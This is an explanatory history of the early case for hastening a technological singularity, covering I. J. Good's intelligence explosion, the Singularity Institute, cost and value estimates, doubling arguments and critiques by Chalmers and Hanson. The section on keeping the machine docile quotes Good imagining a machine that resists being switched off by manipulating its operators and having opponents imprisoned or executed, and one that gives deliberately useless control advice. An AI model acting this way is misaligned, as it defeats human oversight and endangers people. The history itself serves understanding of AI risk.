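# The early case for working toward a technological singularity: its arguments, and the objections of researchers and donors

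## What the advocates proposed and why it needed a justification

A technological singularity is the creation of greater-than-human intelligence through technology, together with the break in history that its proponents expect to follow. Between 1959 and 1965 the British statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine good enough at designing machines would design a better one, which would do the same, and that machines would soon leave human intelligence far behind. Good wanted people to build the first such machine early. A few writers took up his suggestion over the following decades. In 2000 three of them founded an American nonprofit, the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, to carry it out, and they were soon asking programmers to devote their careers to the project and donors to fund it.

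A forecast alone does not justify requests like these. Many researchers doubted that the mechanism would work, donors doubted that their money could make a difference, and the advocates themselves came to think that a singularity could kill everyone. The case for working toward a singularity consists of the arguments advocates made, mostly between 1959 and 2012, to answer such doubts.

### The vocabulary

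On its introductory page, which a blog reprinted as *What is the Singularity?* (2010), the Institute defined the singularity as "the technological creation of smarter-than-human intelligence". The definition covers more than artificial intelligence, which the page lists alongside direct links between brains and computers, biological or genetic enhancement, and scanning a brain finely enough to run a copy of it on a computer. The page puts quality of thought ahead of speed, since even one mind significantly beyond the human range would be a singularity, however slowly it thought. A million-fold speed-up also looked physically possible, because neurons fire at most about 200 times a second and the chips of the day ran at two billion cycles a second. A mind running a million times faster would experience a year in 31 seconds.

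In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design still better ones. Good called this run of improvements an *intelligence explosion*. Later writers call the end product superintelligence. The term "intelligence explosion" is still in technical use. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes the case where AI speeds up only AI software from those where it also has to improve chip technology, or both chip technology and chip production.

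Good's argument starts from a machine that is already better than people at the relevant work, whereas a *seed AI* starts below the human level. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer on AI and one of the Institute's three founders, described it in *The Plan to Singularity* (1999–2000) as a program "initially dumber than human" that can redesign itself repeatedly, using the intelligence gained each time, until it passes the human level. The difference mattered a great deal to a small organisation, because a team that builds a seed AI does not have to build a human-level mind by hand. *Friendly AI* was the Institute's name for a self-improving AI whose goals stay beneficial to people. *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status*, a 2001 announcement carried by the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology group, describes it as "goal architectures for benevolence".

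The advocates called themselves Singularitarians. According to *Singularitarianism*, an entry on LessWrong, a discussion site that grew up around the Institute, Mark Plus coined the word and Yudkowsky narrowed it, in his Singularitarian Principles, to people who actively try to create a singularity for the benefit of humanity as a whole. Others later broadened it to include anyone who expects a singularity.

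### Three meanings of one word

The meaning of "singularity" was less stable. According to Stanislaw Ulam, the mathematician John von Neumann used the word in conversation in the 1950s for a point at which accelerating technology would change human life beyond recognition. The novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge applied it to superhuman intelligence in the 1980s. In a March 2000 letter to a programming magazine, which he reposted to a mailing list in *Re: What is the singularity?* (2001), Yudkowsky described how the meaning changed after that. People began to calculate a date for the event by extending the growth of computing power to an estimate of the brain's. Others asked what would happen if computing speed doubled every two years and the researchers were themselves programs running on the computers. The second doubling would take one year, the third six months, and the fourth three.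 Those intervals add up to four years, so in this calculation the speed becomes infinite on a definite date. After that, any graph that rose to infinity could be called a singularity, including one of world population.

*Three Major Singularity Schools* (Yudkowsky, 2007) distinguishes three positions on the singularity that had been muddled together, each with a modest core claim and a much bolder strong claim.

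| Sense | Core claim | Strong claim | Advocates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technology feeds on itself, so the future will bring more change than the past did | Progress follows smooth curves, usually exponential, so one can date future inventions, AI among them | Ray Kurzweil, John Smart |
| Event horizon (an unpredictable future) | Minds smarter than ours will make the future different in kind | Only an equally smart mind could predict what they do, so that future is wholly unpredictable | Vernor Vinge |
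| Intelligence explosion (self-improving intelligence) | Smarter minds are better at making minds smarter | Each improvement sets off, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, until intelligence reaches physical limits | I. J. Good, Eliezer Yudkowsky |

The core claims support one another, but the strong claims tend to contradict one another. Someone who extends today's growth curves to 2099 assumes that the arrival of superhuman minds won't change them. Under the strong explosion claim, it would change them, because progress would then move at the speed of transistors instead of neurons. According to the strong unpredictability claim, no one can say anything about what 2099 will be like. Yudkowsky chose the labels for these claims, and one of them fits loosely. A commenter on a later *FAI FAQ draft* pointed out that Vinge's best-known paper mentions neither black holes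 nor event horizons.

The choice among these senses matters to an advocate. *What is the Singularity?* (2001), by the futurist Smart, describes a self-organising acceleration that runs through the whole history of the universe, and estimates that it will climax in 20 to 140 years. A donor can do little to affect a process on that scale. Total unpredictability doesn't help the advocate either, since nobody can promise good results from a future about which nothing can be known. Only the third sense, self-improving intelligence, lets a small project have a large effect. In the Institute's account, a single advance in a single technology could transform the whole system. The case for working toward a singularity therefore rests mostly on this third sense, though advocates borrowed from the other two when it suited them.

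### From Good's papers to the Singularity Institute

Good first stated the idea in a report for IBM, *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (Good, 1959). He expected people to hand "all the problems of science and technology" over to the machines, and thought the outcome would be either Utopia or the extermination of the human race. In a fuller essay, *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Good, 1962), he proposed building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then one with that of a baby at many times the expense, and then one with that of a baby Newton for a small percentage more. People would then educate the machine, teach it how it was made, and ask it for a larger and cheaper successor. Good guessed that this would happen in 1978. By 1965 he was writing that human survival depended on building the machine early, and in 1970 he called for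 an association to study the implications.

The roboticist Hans Moravec reached a similar conclusion by considering hardware. In his essay *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, drafted in 1976 and revised in 1978, he estimated that the computers then used for AI research were up to a million times too slow to match the human nervous system, and that engineers could close the gap in ten years. He expected owners to then use the machines as programmers and engineers to improve the machines' own software and hardware. People would "simply be outclassed", even if the machines were benevolent. Moravec welcomed this because he thought a virus, an asteroid or some other accident would eventually destroy a culture that held its machines back.

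The term "singularity" reached a wider technical audience in March 1993, at a symposium that NASA's Lewis Research Center sponsored with the Ohio Aerospace Institute. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), presented there, predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. Vinge said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

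By then people were discussing the subject online, including the Extropians, a movement that hoped to overcome human limits through technology. Luke Muehlhauser's timeline *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012) dates the Extropians' mailing list to 1991 and credits its members with many of the arguments that later writers developed. Yudkowsky's first essay on the subject, "Staring into the Singularity", appeared in November 1996, when he was seventeen. Technical proposals followed from 1998, and *The Plan to Singularity* came out on 1 January 2000. Yudkowsky called the plan an "interventionist timeline", meaning that it described how to change the future and did not claim to predict it. One of its proposals was a nonprofit that could pay full-time staff and accept tax-deductible gifts.

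That nonprofit was founded on 27 July 2000. The *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* names Brian Atkins, Sabine Atkins and Yudkowsky as its founders and says it accepted donations from April 2001. Its potential audience was small, as Smart estimated in 2001 that only a few tens of thousands of people had come across the idea of a singularity. In October 2002 the Institute published introductory pages that included "Why Work Toward the Singularity" and "Why Small Donations Matter", according to Yudkowsky's announcement, *Major site upgrade at singinst.org* (2002). From 2006 to 2012 it ran a yearly conference, the Singularity Summit.

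The Institute then dropped the word "Singularity" from its name. Its *December 2012 Newsletter* told supporters that it had sold the Summit to Singularity University, a separate body, and agreed to change its own name. In January 2013 it became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI. MIRI (2013) said that it changed its name because the two brands were being confused, and that it chose such a general name because researchers had said in market research that they could feel awkward working for an organisation whose name sounded narrow or "partisan".

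### Six questions

Believing that a singularity is possible, or even certain, is not a reason to work for one. In 1863 the novelist Samuel Butler wrote that people were creating their own successors and would in time become the inferior race, which is close to what Moravec later said, but Butler concluded that people should destroy every machine at once. Vinge, who was as confident of the event as anyone, admitted that he would sometimes be more comfortable watching it from a distance of a thousand years. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote in a blog post, *The Singularity Is Far*, that he had not chosen to spend his life on the matter because there were "vastly easier prerequisite questions" that nobody could yet answer.

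To get from the forecast to a career or a cheque, an advocate had to answer six further questions.

1. *Is it worth the cost?* A machine of this kind might take a national effort to build. Good thought it would still be "cheap at the price".
2. *Can it happen?* Vinge himself listed reasons for doubt. The philosophers' arguments against machine minds might be right, or single neurons might compute so much that the hardware of 1993 fell short of the brain by a factor of ten billion.
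3. *Would it be good?* Great power over nature could serve people or finish them, and Good's first paper had allowed for both. The 2002 page "Why Work Toward the Singularity" was the Institute's main attempt to describe the benefits.
4. *Is it urgent?* A good thing that can wait gives way to a good thing that cannot. Yudkowsky's plan set a deadline of 2010 because he expected other, more destructive technologies to arrive at about that time.
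5. *Can anyone influence it?* If competition between firms and armies will produce the machine in any case, one more volunteer may change nothing.
6. *Why give money to this?* Even a sound cause competes with every other use of the same money, and a donor has to believe in the particular organisation as well as in the cause.

The advocates reasoned, openly or not, in terms of expected value, the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. A very large benefit can then make up for a small chance of getting it, so an advocate could concede that the explosion was unlikely and still recommend working on it. But the value of a person's effort depends on how far it shifts the probability or the date of the outcome. If it shifts neither, the effort is worth nothing, however large the benefit, and if it makes a bad outcome more likely, its value is negative.

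### Hastening the event and making it safe

"Working toward the singularity" covered efforts to bring the event about or hasten it. It also covered efforts to ensure that the singularity would go well for people, whenever it came and whoever caused it.

The Institute's stated aim shifted from creating self-improving AI to making such AI safe. *The Plan to Singularity* proposed building a seed AI quickly, by 2010 or preferably 2005, and letting it improve until "it can decide what to do next". The founders' tax filings combined the two aims, giving the Institute's purpose as to "create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". As late as April 2004, the Institute's website described a nonprofit "devoted solely to creating the Singularity", according to a passage copied on Nicolas Nova's blog in *Prospective: The Singularity Institute* (2004). Some years later, *Reducing Long-Term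 Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, gave the aim as reducing the risk of a catastrophe from an intelligence explosion. When the Institute changed its name to MIRI in 2013, it assured supporters that its mission was still "to ensure that the creation of smarter-than-human intelligence benefits society", though this wording no longer committed it to creating anything. By 2023 Yudkowsky was publicly campaigning for a halt to the development of advanced AI.

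Hastening the singularity and making it safe need different arguments. The case for haste is that people lose some good if a beneficial event happens later than it could have, so it assumes that the event will be beneficial. The case for safety work starts from the fear that it will not be, unless somebody prepares. An objection can therefore defeat one case but not the other. If others will build the machine anyway, an advocate of haste can claim at most the time saved, while safety work looks more pressing, provided that it can affect what those others build. Vinge took roughly the safety view in 1993. He thought that no law could stop the event, but that people, as "the initiators", could still choose starting conditions that would do them less harm.

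The jobs can also conflict, because each year a project spends making its machine safe delays the machine by a year. The harm done by the delay depends on what else might happen in the meantime. The early advocates thought they had very little time, because they expected nanotechnology to give people weapons capable of sterilising the planet.

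## I. J. Good's argument that the machine would repay its cost

Good, a statistician, treated building the machine as a gamble. In December 1958 he told an audience at IBM's research laboratory that anyone deciding how much to spend on artificial brains had to guess how likely various degrees of success were. In that lecture, which IBM printed in 1959, and in his papers of 1962 and 1965, he offered guesses at what the machine would cost, what it would be worth and how likely it was to succeed.

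### The price

The lecture was about the perceptron, a network of artificial neurons that the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt hoped to train to recognise shapes. Rosenblatt had a $100,000 grant to continue. Good suggested that a machine capable of designing a better one might cost a thousand times as much, $100 million, and guessed that a really useful artificial brain was about twenty years away. He thought that no mechanical brain would be much use until it came close to some critical size, and that a great many excellent machines would follow soon afterwards. A backer would therefore have to pay for most of the project before seeing much return.

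In the 1962 essay, Good described a sequence of machines, from the equivalent of a small lizard to that of a baby Newton. Evolution took billions of years to produce a human baby, but only about the last million of those years involved human forms. Good inferred that the main problem was to match the lizard, an animal limited by its small brain, and that the later steps were mostly a matter of money.

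The time evolution took is a doubtful guide to how much effort engineers will need. Good had said in 1958 that evolution is wasteful and blind, whereas designers can select intelligently. That is a reason to expect engineers to be faster, but not to find the same stages hard. The step from lizard to baby also assumes that a bigger brain of the same general kind will be cleverer. In a note to the essay, Good admitted that a brain above a certain size might be impossible to organise, just as a company or a country can be too large, and that this would explain why people are not more intelligent. He preferred two explanations that would not apply to a machine, namely that a neuron may already be as small as it can be without too much noise in its signals, and that a larger head would make a person top-heavy.

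In 1962, Good estimated the cost at 10^(8.7 ± 1) dollars, or about $500 million, with a range from $50 million to $5 billion. Muehlhauser (2016) quotes this estimate in a study of old AI forecasts for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation. Good said he had gone so high because the human cortex has some ten billion neurons. At $500 million, the estimate allows five cents per neuron, whereas his 1965 paper allowed ten dollars per neuron.

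| Text | Cost | When Good expected the machine |
|---|---|---|
| IBM report, 1959 | $100 million | In 20 years, multiplied or divided by 1.5 (about 1972 to 1989) |
| Essay, 1962 | About $500 million, within a factor of ten either way | 1978 |
| Paper, 1965 | $100 billion to simulate every neuron of a brain | More probably than not within the twentieth century |

The estimated cost rose a thousandfold in six years, though the three figures do not measure quite the same thing. The last is for copying a brain neuron by neuron, and Good hoped for something cheaper. By 1970, according to Muehlhauser, Good was predicting an ultraintelligent machine for about 1994, give or take ten years, which was sixteen years later than the date he had guessed in 1962.

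### Bowden's objection and the falling price

In August 1962 the computer pioneer B. V. Bowden said on British television that there was no point in building a machine with a man's intelligence, since it is easier to make human brains "by the usual method". Good reported the remark in his 1965 paper and agreed that a machine with only ordinary abilities would be uneconomical. But he thought it "fairly probable" that anyone who could build such a machine could build an ultraintelligent one for double the cost, and he took Bowden's remark as proof that highly intelligent people can overlook the intelligence explosion.

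Bowden was comparing the cost of a machine with that of a worker. Good was proposing a machine that would design better machines, so its builders could spread its cost over everything it went on to design. His reply depends heavily on the word "double", for which he gave no calculation. If twice the parts produced only a slightly better mind, Bowden's comparison would still hold. At $20,000 a year each, $100 billion would employ 100,000 human researchers for fifty years. Good's reply also requires the intelligence explosion to happen, which others came to dispute.

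Good wrote in 1962 that if machine intelligence had a ceiling, the main hope of explosive progress in science would lie with "specially bred men and women". He thought a ceiling was unlikely, but allowed that one might exist until such people had been bred to remove it.

A large enough fall in price would answer Bowden's objection without an intelligence explosion, and by the late 1970s there was a price trend to extrapolate. In *The Endless Frontier and The Thinking Machine*, Moravec (1978) estimated the price of a computer as powerful as a human brain. He assumed that the brain had 40 billion neurons, each able to change state a thousand times a second, and calculated that it was about a million times as powerful as the PDP-10, a computer that many AI researchers then used. His earlier essay had put the gap at up to a million times. A $10 million scientific computer was more than a hundred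 times as fast as a PDP-10, so Moravec reasoned that ten thousand of them, running the right program, should be as intelligent as a person. They would cost $100 billion, which he called "an offer easily refused". Good had reached the same sum by pricing neurons.

But the cost of computing had fallen tenfold every five years since the 1950s. At that rate, the $100 billion machine of 1978 would cost $1 billion after ten years and $10 million after twenty. Moravec likewise forecast a $10 million machine by the start of the twenty-first century. He also estimated that circuits wired for a particular task could do about a thousand times as much as the same parts arranged as a general-purpose computer. Dividing $10 million by a thousand gives $10,000, and Moravec expected human-equivalent machines to cost "a year's salary" within twenty years. At that price, a machine could compete with an employee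 on cost, so Bowden's objection would no longer apply.

Even a large error in estimating the brain's power changes a forecast of this kind very little. Moravec checked his estimate against programs that imitate the retina, but he converted 10,000 operations a second into 3 million an hour instead of 36 million. The corrected check makes the brain about ten times as powerful as he supposed, and the machine of 1978 then costs $1 trillion. On his trend, that delays the forecast by only five years. His assumption that the machine would have "the right program" is weaker. He priced only the hardware, and he admitted that the date when anyone would write the software was controversial.

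Falling prices also gave buyers a reason to wait. By Moravec's figures, delaying the purchase from 1978 to 1983 would save $90 billion. An advocate of buying early had to show that five years without the machine would cost the world more than that, which required some idea of what the machine was worth.

### The value

In 1965, Good estimated the value of an ultraintelligent machine by comparing it with the economist John Maynard Keynes. Another economist, C. F. Carter, had put Keynes's value to the world at no less than £100 billion, though Good did not explain how Carter reached this figure. Good argued that the machine would by definition be worth far more than Keynes. Because it would also improve humanity's chances of surviving indefinitely, he thought that one "megakeynes", a million times Keynes's value, might not be too high an estimate. That is £10^17, or about £30 million for each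 of the roughly three billion people then alive.

Good was much less hopeful about raising money. He doubted that anyone would put up more than a millikeynes (£100 million, a thousandth of Keynes's value). Even that might be hard to get "without first building the machine!" He hoped that by about 1980 the feats of people working very closely with computers would encourage donors to make large grants.

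A project breaks even when the chance of success multiplied by the value of success equals its cost.

- For a millikeynes, the chance needed is £10^8 divided by £10^17, or one in a billion.
- For the full $100 billion, about £36 billion at the exchange rate of the time, it is roughly one in three million.

Good thought the machine more likely than not to arrive within the century, so on his estimates the case for building it was overwhelming. His estimate of its cost had risen a thousandfold since 1959, but this made no practical difference. When he called the machine "cheap at the price" in 1962, he had no figure for its value, but a figure this large would have supported that claim at almost any price.

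Good's valuation of the machine is much less secure than his division. The machine is worth more than Keynes "by definition" only if value follows from intellect, the only quality Good's definition mentions. Keynes was valuable because of what he was trying to do and because governments took his advice. A more capable economist with worse aims might have done as much harm as Keynes did good. Good also did not derive the factor of a million, which represents the survival of the human race, a different kind of benefit from anything Carter priced.

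### The uncertain sign

In the sentence that introduces the megakeynes, Good conceded that "the sign is uncertain". The machine might make people redundant, in which case its value would be a very large negative number. He did not develop the point, and went on to discuss how much money a project could raise.

It does more damage than he allowed. Let C be the cost of the project, p the chance that it produces the machine, V the size of the machine's effect on the world, and q the chance that the effect is good. If a bad machine does as much harm as a good one does good, then

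expected gain = p × V × (2q − 1) − C.

The break-even chance of one in a billion assumes that q is 1, meaning that the machine is certain to be beneficial. If q is one half, the term containing V disappears and the expected loss is the project's cost, however large V is. If a millikeynes (£100 million) buys a one-in-a-thousand chance of building the machine, and V is a megakeynes, then a 51% chance of the machine turning out well gives an expected gain of about £2 trillion, while a 49% chance gives an expected loss of about the same amount. The project's cost is negligible by comparison.

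A larger V therefore gives no reason to build the machine and only increases the loss from being wrong about q. The condition is stricter if the harm could exceed the benefit. If the harm would be three times as large as the benefit, q has to exceed three quarters.

The argument can be rescued by claiming that people are in grave danger without the machine, since whether to build it depends on whether it improves their chances of survival. Suppose they have one chance in ten of surviving if nobody builds it. A machine equally likely to save or destroy them (q = 1/2) would raise their chances to one in two, so it would be worth building. If their chances without it were nine in ten, the same machine would lower them to one in two.

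Good (1965) opened *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* by declaring that "the survival of man depends on the early construction" of such a machine. Most of his argument depends on this claim, but he gave it very little support. In his discussion of the machine's value, he named no particular danger, did not estimate how likely people were to survive without the machine, and did not explain why it had to come early. He said only that the machines would create social problems and might be able to solve those, along with the ones "created by microbes and men".

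The danger Good had in mind was most likely nuclear war. In *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, an extract from his book on the risks of AI, the documentary filmmaker Barrat links the sentence to the arms race and the Cuban missile crisis. Good gave the first of the talks behind the paper in October 1962, the month of the crisis. Barrat also points to Good's war service at Bletchley Park, where he worked with Alan Turing on breaking German codes and saw computing machines help defeat a mortal enemy. Barrat is inferring Good's motives, though Good himself later said he had written the sentence during the Cold War.

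For Good's argument to work, the danger of nuclear war must be real and the machine must reduce it. But two hostile powers might well fight over such a machine, or with it. Good's answer, in the 1962 essay, was that there should sooner or later be a single machine under the control of the United Nations. If America and Russia each built one first, he expected the two machines to meet at a summit conference, possibly by satellite, and "presumably" decide to join themselves into one. He gave no reason why the machines would prefer this to serving the governments that built them.

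Other writers repeated the survival claim more cautiously. In 1974 Julius Lukasiewicz wrote that human survival may depend on building the machine early, but immediately added that the machine might instead take over and make people redundant. The timeline *AI Risk & Opportunity* reproduces the passage. The survival claim did not specify a danger, and the Singularity Institute's founders later tried to supply one by arguing from nanotechnology.

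### Keeping the machine docile

The argument so far depends on q, the chance that the machine turns out well, and Good considered how to raise it. In 1958 he said that the important thing would be to give the machines "the aim of serving human beings". In 1962 he responded to the objection that machines cannot have motives because they feel neither pleasure nor pain. He said that homing missiles already behave as if they had motives, and that perhaps machines could have feelings. He was defending the idea that a machine can have aims, and his response doesn't explain how a designer could give it the right ones.

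Good wrote in 1965 that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last thing people had to invent only if it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control", a condition that, as Barrat observes, people who quote Good usually leave out. Good was relying on the machine to explain how to control it. But people could trust its advice only if it was already docile, and a machine that was not docile would have good reason to recommend a method that did not work. At best, a little docility at the beginning might be enough, if people used it to secure more before the machine surpassed them. In 1982 Good made a similar suggestion about ethics. He wrote that philosophers had failed to settle their problems in 2,500 years, and that one approach was to build the machine first and ask it to solve them.

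Good did not think that people could just turn a dangerous machine off. *AI Risk & Opportunity* quotes a 1970 passage in which he imagined how a machine might defend itself by giving advice. It could recommend its own operators, have them well paid, and choose older men who would not worry about losing their jobs, then later replace them with robots. It could also make its opponents look ridiculous and eventually have them imprisoned or executed. Good concluded that people had to watch the machine's motives, as they should with politicians.

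In *Some future social repercussions of computers*, Good (1970) drew a different practical conclusion than he had in 1965, and proposed starting an association to deal with the dangers of an ultraintelligent machine. He argued that even if the chance of getting the machine soon was small, the repercussions would be so enormous, "good or bad", that it was not too early to think about them. He hoped for a thorough discussion of the implications and safeguards by 1980.

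The argument for Good's association still relies on enormous stakes and small probabilities, but uncertainty about whether the machine would be good or bad doesn't weaken it. Building the machine gains or loses V depending on how things turn out. Research into whether the machine would be good, and how to make it so, benefits from a large V in both cases, because the findings help people decide whether to go ahead or stop. Good's valuation therefore supports his association much better than it supports building the machine, as long as the association can discover something and somebody acts on it.

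Good also considered how bad the worst outcome would be. If the machines took over and people died out, and if machines cannot be conscious, a complex society would carry on with nobody to experience it. He gave this "zombie" world a utility of zero. He ranked it above many past human societies, in which most people lived in misery and a few in luxury, because he thought their utility was negative. Extinction would still deprive people of a good chance of surviving indefinitely, which he valued in 1965 at something like a megakeynes.

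Good grew more pessimistic late in life. In 1998 the Computer Society of the IEEE, an engineers' professional body, gave him its Computer Pioneer Award and asked him for a biography. He wrote one in the third person. Nobody read it out at the ceremony, but his longtime assistant Leslie Pendleton later gave Barrat a copy. In it Good recalled his sentence about the survival of man and said he now suspected that "survival" should be replaced by "extinction". This is one sentence in a playful note, and "suspects" is his own word, so it is hardly a worked-out retraction. His reason for the change was that international competition made it impossible to prevent the machines from taking over, and he said people were behaving like lemmings. In 1962 he had trusted the American and Russian machines to settle that competition between themselves.

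## Whether self-improvement would produce an explosion

Good believed that an ultraintelligent machine would "unquestionably" start an intelligence explosion. His reply to Bowden depended on this claim, as did most later arguments for working toward a singularity. His only reason was that such a machine would be better than people at designing machines. That makes it likely that the second machine would improve on the first, but it doesn't establish how large the improvement would be, how long it would take, or whether the third machine would improve on the second by as much.

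### The doubling argument

An increase in speed is the easiest kind of self-improvement to calculate. The American researcher Ray Solomonoff had worked since the 1950s on programs that learn from examples. *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (Solomonoff, 1985) considered what would happen once machines could do computer science as well as people. The price of computing was then halving about every four years. He assumed that this rate depended on the number of computer scientists, so if machines doubled the research community, the price would halve every two years. Cheaper computing would let the same budget buy more artificial researchers, who would make computing cheaper still.

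Let N be the size of the research community, counting both people and machines, and x the computing power that a dollar buys, with both equal to 1 at the start. Let R be the yearly budget, in units that make R = 1 enough to buy machines equal to the whole human community at starting prices. Then

dN/dt = R × x

d(ln x)/dt = A × N

where A = (ln 2)/4, so that x doubles every four years for as long as N stays at 1. Together these give

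dN/dt = A(N² − 1)/2 + R.

The N² term makes the community reach infinite size in a finite time for any positive budget. With R = 1 this takes under five years, with a tenth of that budget about eleven years, and with a hundredth between 21 and 22. A budget a hundred times smaller therefore makes the wait less than five times as long.

Solomonoff guessed that hardware equal to a brain cost $10 million in 1985 and that ten thousand such machines would match the world's computer scientists. On his price trend, the ten thousand machines would cost $100 million in total by 2025, and with spending of $10 million a year from then on, his equations would reach infinity in about 2036. Because such results usually mean that the equations have stopped being valid, he expected only that the community would grow at least a hundredfold in those eleven years. He also noted that prices had kept falling because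 engineers kept finding radically new technologies, from vacuum tubes to integrated circuits, and that expecting more such discoveries was a matter of faith.

Yudkowsky's 1996 essay "Staring into the Singularity" contains a shorter version, which the philosopher David Chalmers later quoted in a study of the whole argument, Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*. It leaves out the budget and assumes that computing speed doubles every two *subjective* years, meaning two years' worth of thinking at the researchers' own pace. If the researchers are programs running on the computers they improve, each doubling takes half as long as the last, which gives the four-year total that Yudkowsky repeated in his letter of 2000:

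2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4 years.

The doubling argument requires that thinking be the only thing that takes time. In his 2008 post *Sustained Strong Recursion*, Yudkowsky himself later considered what would happen if Intel's engineers had much faster computers on their desks. He expected almost no change, perhaps a doubling every seventeen months instead of eighteen, because computing power was not what limited their research. The doubling argument needs faster chips to make the engineers themselves faster, but even then they would have to wait for factories and tests. Suppose that a doubling takes eighteen months of thought and six months of building and testing, and that only the thought speeds up. The intervals are then 24 months, 15, 10.5 and so on, never falling below six. Ten doublings take about eight years, instead of the four they would take if building and testing sped up too, and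 the speed never becomes infinite.

Each doubling must also take no more thought than the one before, although engineers presumably find the easiest improvements first. The machines must be faster than the engineers they replace and just as good. And the laws of physics must leave room for further improvement. Chalmers accepted that they would eventually stop the process, but thought human brains were unlikely to be anywhere near the limit.

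The economist Robin Hanson objected on the Extropians' mailing list in November 1996, the month the essay appeared. He argued that computer power is not the same as smartness, and that Yudkowsky still had to show why computer power should double every two subjective years. In *Singularity*, Hanson (1998) asked whose thinking was supposed to determine how fast computers improve. If it was the thinking of all humanity, computers should have improved as the population grew, even in the centuries before anyone was building them. If it was the thinking of hardware researchers, the doubling time should have shortened as their numbers rose. Hanson believed that it had not, but he asked whether anyone had figures.

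Yudkowsky replied the same day, saying that the passage only illustrated positive feedback and "does not describe a plausible situation". He kept the weaker claim that the human rate of progress is no longer a guide once technology can improve the minds that do the research. Hanson replied that the passage was by far the most technical argument about timing on Yudkowsky's web pages.

### How strong the feedback has to be

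Positive feedback does not necessarily produce an explosion. Money in a savings account earns interest on its interest, yet it grows by the same percentage every year. A simple model shows what more an explosion needs:

dI/dt = c × I^k

Here, I is intelligence, c sets the overall pace, and the exponent k measures how strongly a gain in intelligence speeds up further gains. Each doubling of I takes 2^(1 − k) times as long as the one before.

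- If k is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last. Intelligence keeps growing, but ever more slowly in percentage terms.
- If k is exactly 1, every doubling takes the same time, which is exponential growth.
- If k is above 1, the doublings get shorter and I becomes infinite at a definite time. From a starting level I₀, that time is I₀^(1 − k) / (c(k − 1)).

The following figures assume that the first doubling takes two years.

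| k | First four doublings, in years | Ten doublings (about a thousandfold) | Infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2, 2.8, 4, 5.7 | About 150 years | Never |
| 1 | 2, 2, 2, 2 | 20 years | Never |
| 1.1 | 2, 1.9, 1.7, 1.6 | 15 years | After about 30 years |
| 1.5 | 2, 1.4, 1, 0.7 | 6.6 years | After 6.8 years |
| 2 | 2, 1, 0.5, 0.25 | Just under 4 years | After 4 years |

The doubling argument is the case where k is 2, and Solomonoff's equation approaches the same case as N becomes large.

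Whether growth becomes infinite in finite time matters less than one might expect. A process with k = 1.1 explodes and one with k = 1 does not, but they take 15 and 20 years, respectively, to grow a thousandfold. An exponential process that doubled every month would get there in ten months, sooner than anything in the table. *Against the singularity hypothesis*, a philosophical critique, accordingly separates the claim that some quantity will grow at an accelerating rate from the claim that this growth will cause a discontinuity in human history.

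The value of k depends on whether researchers improve faster than their problems get harder. Suppose a machine with twice the intelligence does twice as much research in a year. If each doubling of intelligence needs the same amount of research as the last, it takes half as long and k is 2. If it needs twice as much, it takes just as long and k is 1. If it needs four times as much, it takes twice as long and k is 0. Nobody in the early debate had a measurement that could show which case was right.

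### Chalmers's premises

Chalmers divided the argument into steps so that opponents would have to say which step they rejected. He used "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average person, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent person, and "AI++" for one as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse.

1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
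3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

Chalmers concluded that there will be AI++ before too long. He qualified each premise with "absent defeaters", which allows for a war, a ban or a simple lack of interest. By "before long" he meant within centuries, and by "soon after" he meant within decades. He thought human-level AI more likely than not by 2100 but would have been surprised to see it within thirty years. Such a cautious conclusion gives little support to a plan like Yudkowsky's, which called for a seed AI by 2010.

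Chalmers defended the first premise by arguing that the brain is a machine that people should eventually be able to simulate, and that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight. The second premise requires that people make AI by an *extendible* method, one they can easily improve to get a more intelligent result. Ordinary reproduction creates human-level intelligence but is not extendible. Copying a brain is not extendible either, since a more accurate copy is no more intelligent. Chalmers expected programs and learning algorithms to be extendible, as most software is.

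The third premise is the intelligence explosion, and it depends on what Chalmers called the *proportionality thesis*, which holds that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. He thought this was the most promising place to attack the argument. A 10% gain in intelligence might allow only a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%. If the gains keep halving, intelligence levels off about 21% above where it began and never reaches AI++.

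The thesis also assumes that intelligence is one measurable thing, but Chalmers showed that the argument doesn't need this assumption. It needs some capacity that amplifies itself and correlates with the abilities people care about. Programming skill, for example, amplifies itself because it helps a system create systems that program even better. An explosion in programming skill would probably also increase scientific ability, but Chalmers was less sure that it would increase the capacity to be happy.

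Advocates of a seed AI needed more than this, because their program was supposed to start improving itself while still less intelligent than a person. Chalmers allowed that such a program was possible in principle, but said that humanity was the clearest example of a system able to amplify intelligence. Attempts to make programs improve themselves had a poor record. Solomonoff noted that Allen Newell and Herbert Simon had failed to get their General Problem Solver, an early reasoning program, to improve its own methods. Douglas Lenat's Eurisko, which discovered useful rules of thumb in several fields, had not found good ones for improving itself.

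### Harder problems and slower surroundings

The fullest early criticism came in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* (Hanson, 1998). Hanson invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's idea. Thirteen did, Vinge replied, and two weeks of open debate followed on the Extropians' list.

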